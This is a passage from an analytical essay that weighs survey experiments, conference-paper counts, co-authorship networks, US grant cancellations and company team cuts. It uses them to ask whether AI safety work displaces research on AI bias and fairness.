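The best experiments on displacement concern public opinion. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online surveys in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its present harms, such as bias, or about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The items were real news rewritten by ChatGPT in one newspaper's style so that only the content differed.

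Participants then rated whether AI could cause each outcome, how likely the outcome was and how much it would matter. The table shows how the existential-risk items changed their ratings. The adjusted P value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the items had no effect, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. The researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and about three would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance even if the items had no effect.

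| Rating | Survey and scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First, 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Third, 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First, 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
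| | Third, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one result supports the critics. In the second survey, people who had read about existential risk thought immediate harms would matter less, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. This effect did not appear in the third survey, which was larger. Its figures imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points, so a true fall of more than 0.2 points is unlikely. Every group in the third survey also rated AI as more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

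These experiments are good evidence that a few alarming stories do not make people care less about bias. But participants rated each risk separately, so they could raise one rating without lowering another, whereas a newspaper editor with room for five AI stories has to leave something out. Participants also read the items only once and answered in the same survey. Hoes, quoted by the University of Zurich, concludes that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present ones.

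The surveys did not test ministers and funders, who work with fixed budgets. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the result therefore leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can hide documented harms. Kyle's replacement of bias with criminal misuse at the British institute may be an example.

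### Conference papers

The largest count of research papers comes from Silva and Oduro, who used a language model to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading AI conferences based on their titles and abstracts. Seven of the conferences cover machine learning or language processing, and three specialise in ethics.

| | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All papers | 6,946 | 20,160 |
| Safety papers | 34 (0.5%) | 1,282 (6.4%) |
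| Ethics papers | 318 (4.6%) | 1,213 (6.0%) |
| Ethics papers that focus on race | 17 | 69 |

Safety papers overtook ethics papers in number in 2025, but ethics papers still almost quadrupled while the total number of papers at the conferences almost tripled. The share of ethics papers fell only at the seven general conferences, to 4.2%. Those seven still accepted 836 ethics papers in 2025, more than twice as many as all ten conferences accepted in 2020.

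Safety and ethics together rose from about 5% of papers to more than 12%, so most of safety's new share came from other subjects in machine learning. Ethics might still have grown faster without safety, as in the foundation example. The timing doesn't help decide this, because safety papers increased most sharply between 2023 and 2024, soon after ChatGPT gave researchers a new kind of system to study.

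Ethics is also a broader category than bias. About 42% of the ethics papers concern fairness and discrimination, and 23% concern privacy. Silva and Oduro report that fairness stayed near 40% of ethics papers throughout, which suggests that the number of fairness papers rose from roughly 130 in 2020 to nearly 500 in 2025.

None of this evidence tests the effect of the narrower agendas. The British institute and the drafters of the EU code dropped or demoted bias in February and March 2025, when researchers had already written many of that year's conference papers. If these changes or cancelled grants discouraged work on bias, the effect would show up mainly from 2026 onwards.

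### Why so few safety papers mention race

Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mention race in the title or abstract, and 6 of those mention it only in passing. The number is low partly because Silva and Oduro put each paper in only one class, and classified work on social bias in language models as ethics unless the paper treated it mainly as a safety problem of advanced models. A paper on whether a new model ranks Black applicants lower would therefore count as ethics, no matter how advanced the model was.

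Silva and Oduro acknowledge this and offer three measures that they consider independent of the classes. One counts the safety papers that mention race, but the same rule has removed most papers about racial bias from that group. The other two are better because they depend on what researchers wrote and where they published it. Of 254 papers that focus on race, only 3 describe the harm in the language of safety. More than half of the 254 appeared at the three ethics conferences, which publish 2.5% of all the papers.

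The rule is a poor excuse for one group of safety papers, the 91 evaluations of harm and trustworthiness. Silva and Oduro defined this category to include biased outputs, but none of the 91 papers treats race as a substantial topic. Some may report results by race in the body of the paper, which a reading of abstracts would miss.

So safety researchers rarely present racial bias as their subject. It is less clear whether they have taken anything away from researchers who do, partly because few of the papers counted as safety are about catastrophic risks. Only 28 of the 2,182 papers are mainly about biological risk, dangerous capabilities, scheming by models, or ways to control models. Nearly three-quarters are about interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), attacking models to find weaknesses, or training them to behave as intended. These methods can also be used to improve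 fairness. Karvonen and Marks, for example, used interpretability to reduce the racial gap in hiring decisions, though their paper would probably count as ethics under the classification rules used here.

### Two research communities

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, selected 6,442 safety and ethics papers from twelve conferences and labelled each one by its keywords. They then linked researchers who had written a paper together, leaving out anyone with only one paper. They found that 83.1% of collaborations were within safety or within ethics. If two groups of equal size mixed at random, the figure would be about 50%.

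The camps are less distinct than this suggests. Of the 4,564 researchers in the network, 51% had both safety and ethics keywords in their work. The keywords also overlap in meaning, since "AI transparency" counts as a safety keyword and "transparency" as an ethics keyword.

Roytburg and Miller claim that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the safety and ethics camps, but their detailed results are about researchers, not papers. They looked for the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety researcher and each ethics researcher, and the best-connected 5% of researchers appeared on 88.1% of those chains. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. Almost all of the concentration therefore comes from a few people having many co-authors, which would be true no matter how the field was divided.

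Another of their measures gives a similarly mild result. Chains of at most five co-author links connected 16.9% of pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when the safety and ethics labels were assigned at random. Pairs of ethics researchers were connected slightly less often, at 15.0%, because ethics researchers are more scattered.

Safety and fairness researchers mostly work apart, but that is weak evidence that one field displaces the other. Researchers who seldom work together can both do well, or can compete for the same funder without meeting. Roytburg and Miller don't try to settle whether one group distracts from the other. The separation matters more for the quality of bias tests, since a safety team without a fairness researcher may not know that a short benchmark can fail to predict bias in longer tasks.

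### Cancelled grants in the United States

Fairness research has clearly lost money from one source, the National Science Foundation (NSF), which is the main public funder of American computing research. In April 2025 the NSF began cancelling grants it no longer considered a priority. It objected to work that would "preference some groups at the expense of others", according to The New York Times' *National Science Foundation Terminates Hundreds of Active Research Awards* (2025). By 21 May it had ended more than 1,700 grants, according to AERA's *NSF Continues Grant Terminations* (2025). Officials ended or froze more than 3,800 grants that year from the NSF and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, leaving about $3 billion unspent, according to Science News' *See the alarming extent of NIH and NSF funding cuts in 2025*.

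Nobody seems to have counted how many of these grants were for fairness in AI, and the number is hard to estimate from the totals. About 800 of the 1,700 were for science education and nearly 300 for social science, which leaves some 600 for every other field, including computing. According to *NSF's grant cuts fall heaviest on scientists from underrepresented groups*, an article reposted by Chicago State University, more than half of the first 1,500 were meant to bring a wider range of people into science, which is a different aim from measuring whether software discriminates.

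Some of the lost projects concerned bias in software. Indianapolis Business Journal's *Federal science cuts roil university labs* mentions a computer scientist who was studying how AI tools could reduce bias in medical information. *Political and Ideological Pressure in Software Engineering Research* (2026) describes the loss of two grants for GenderMag, a method for finding features of software that serve one sex less well. It adds that some researchers changed direction to keep supporting their students. Lists of cancelled grants don't include those changes, so they understate the loss.

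A list of programme names can also exaggerate how much work on bias is being done. NIH set up AIM-AHEAD to support work on AI and health equity, and the programme announced that it still made 77 awards in its fourth year. One of its calls sought trustworthy AI that would advance health "for All Americans", and AIM-AHEAD's *Year 4 Call for Proposals Released* barred funded programmes from selecting participants by race or sex. A researcher could still study why a diagnostic tool fails some patients under such a call, but it is unknown how many have done so.

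New funding has also become harder to get. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) reports that NSF's total funding held steady in the 2025 fiscal year, but that the agency made about 20% fewer new grants and approved 19% of applications, down from 26%. Researchers may conclude that they need to follow a few national priorities, which no longer include fairness, and universities may hire accordingly. *New Grant Disruptions at NSF* (Ross, 2026) reported in May that new grants had "slowed to a trickle" and that NSF had not updated its public list of cancellations since June 2025.

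### What caused the cancellations

NSF said in court that it chose which grants to cancel by searching for keywords taken from a 2024 report by Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, according to Higher Ed Dive's *Inside the Federal Keywords that Canceled Billions in Research Funding* (2026). The keywords included "discrimination", "prejudice" and "minority", which are hard to avoid in a paper on biased hiring software. Slightly more than half of the grants NSF cancelled were among the 3,483 that Cruz's report had listed as political, according to Education Week (2025).

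If safety work had displaced fairness work, we would expect some of the money to have gone to safety. According to an announcement from the researchers' side in the lawsuit, published by Chambers, NSF and several other agencies admitted that they had not moved the cancelled funds to other grant programmes. The administration did not favour safety in its language either. When NIST rewrote its research agreement in 2025, it deleted "AI safety" along with "AI fairness", as The New York Sun's *After a Campaign Against DEI, Trump Administration and Allies Turn Their Attention* noted.

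The American losses therefore came from a separate political decision, part of the campaign against diversity programmes and "woke AI". Officials would probably have made the same cuts even if no one had worried about AI-assisted weapons. Cruz published his list in October 2024, before any of the main agendas had dropped bias, so changes to those agendas probably did not make the first wave of cuts easier. A critic could still argue that later cuts were easier because experts had stopped calling fairness research part of safety.

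The courts may reverse some of the damage. In May 2026, the Ninth Circuit upheld an order protecting University of California researchers in *Thakur v. Trump*, holding that ending grants because of the views the grants seemed to express on diversity probably violates the First Amendment. The Justice Department has asked the Supreme Court to review the case. But in September 2025, a different judge refused to halt more than 1,600 NSF grant cancellations, worth over $1 billion, while a separate lawsuit continued, according to The Guardian (2025).

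Researchers who win back funding in court don't always keep it. In April 2026 NSF suspended 18 grants at Berkeley, alleging that researchers had not fully disclosed foreign funding. Ross found that NSF had cancelled two of the 18 in 2025 and the court had restored them.

### Money in Britain and from foundations

Britain has had no known wave of cancellations like NSF's. It also had little dedicated funding to cut, since the Fairness Innovation Challenge was small and the later fund for AI assurance is not reserved for work on bias. There seem to be no public figures for British funders' total spending on fairness research, so neither side can show that it rose or fell after February 2025.

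Private funding offers some support for the view that work on severe risks and work on bias can both grow. In November 2023, five months after leading AI scientists and executives signed a statement on the risk of extinction, ten American foundations announced that they would put more than $200 million into AI work in the public interest, much of it on present harms. The pledge had no fixed timetable, but the surge of interest in existential risk that spring evidently did not stop the foundations from committing money to present harms.

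### Company teams

The best-known cuts to company ethics teams happened before the safety agendas narrowed. Twitter laid off most of its machine-learning ethics team in November 2022, shortly after Elon Musk bought the company. Microsoft closed its ethics and society team in early 2023 during a round of 10,000 layoffs, though it kept a separate office for responsible AI. In November 2023, Meta broke up its Responsible AI team and moved most of its members to work on generative AI.

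In May 2024 OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, which had been working on how to control AI systems more capable than people. Safety teams should have been secure if companies had been replacing fairness staff with safety staff. Companies seem instead to have prioritized products over both kinds of team. The overall trend in staff is unknown, because these are a handful of cases that reached the press and companies don't publish how many people work on bias.

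Political pressure on companies has grown since then. In March 2025 the House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and ten other technology companies. The Star's *Tech industry tried reducing AI's pervasive bias* (2025) reports that the committee was investigating past efforts to "advance equity" in AI and to curb "harmful and biased outputs". A company's lawyers might advise against starting a fairness project, or against writing down its results. The New York Sun called the administration's influence on commercial products "more indirect" than its influence on grants. There are no published figures on how many projects companies have dropped because of that influence.

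### Time to run tests

Displacement is most plausible inside a safety institute, where a scientist who spends a month studying cyberattacks can't spend that month studying bias in hiring. How much bias testing this displaces depends on the skills each test needs.

Silva and Oduro's figures on research methods give a rough idea:

| Method or evidence | Share of safety papers | Share of ethics papers |
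|---|---|---|
| Automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Evidence from systems in use | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

A team that can score a model's answers to thousands of questions about pathogens can also run thousands of name-swap tests. The two jobs compete for the same people and computers, but name-swap tests take so little staff time and computing that the institute would give up little security work to run them.

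Audits and studies of affected people need skills that few safety researchers use in their published work, so cancelling a weapons test would not free anyone to do them. An institute would have to hire for them, and this work would then compete with security work more for money than for scientists' time. Conference papers may not reflect the skills of an institute's staff exactly, since institutes publish much of their testing in their own reports.

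Some tests, such as the government institutes' comparison of safeguards in ten languages, serve both security and fairness, so the two don't compete there.

Records of how an institute's staff spent their time before and after it changed its agenda would show whether security tests had displaced bias tests. The British institute is not known to have published such records. It also has no known bias tests from before February 2025, so there may have been very little bias work to displace.
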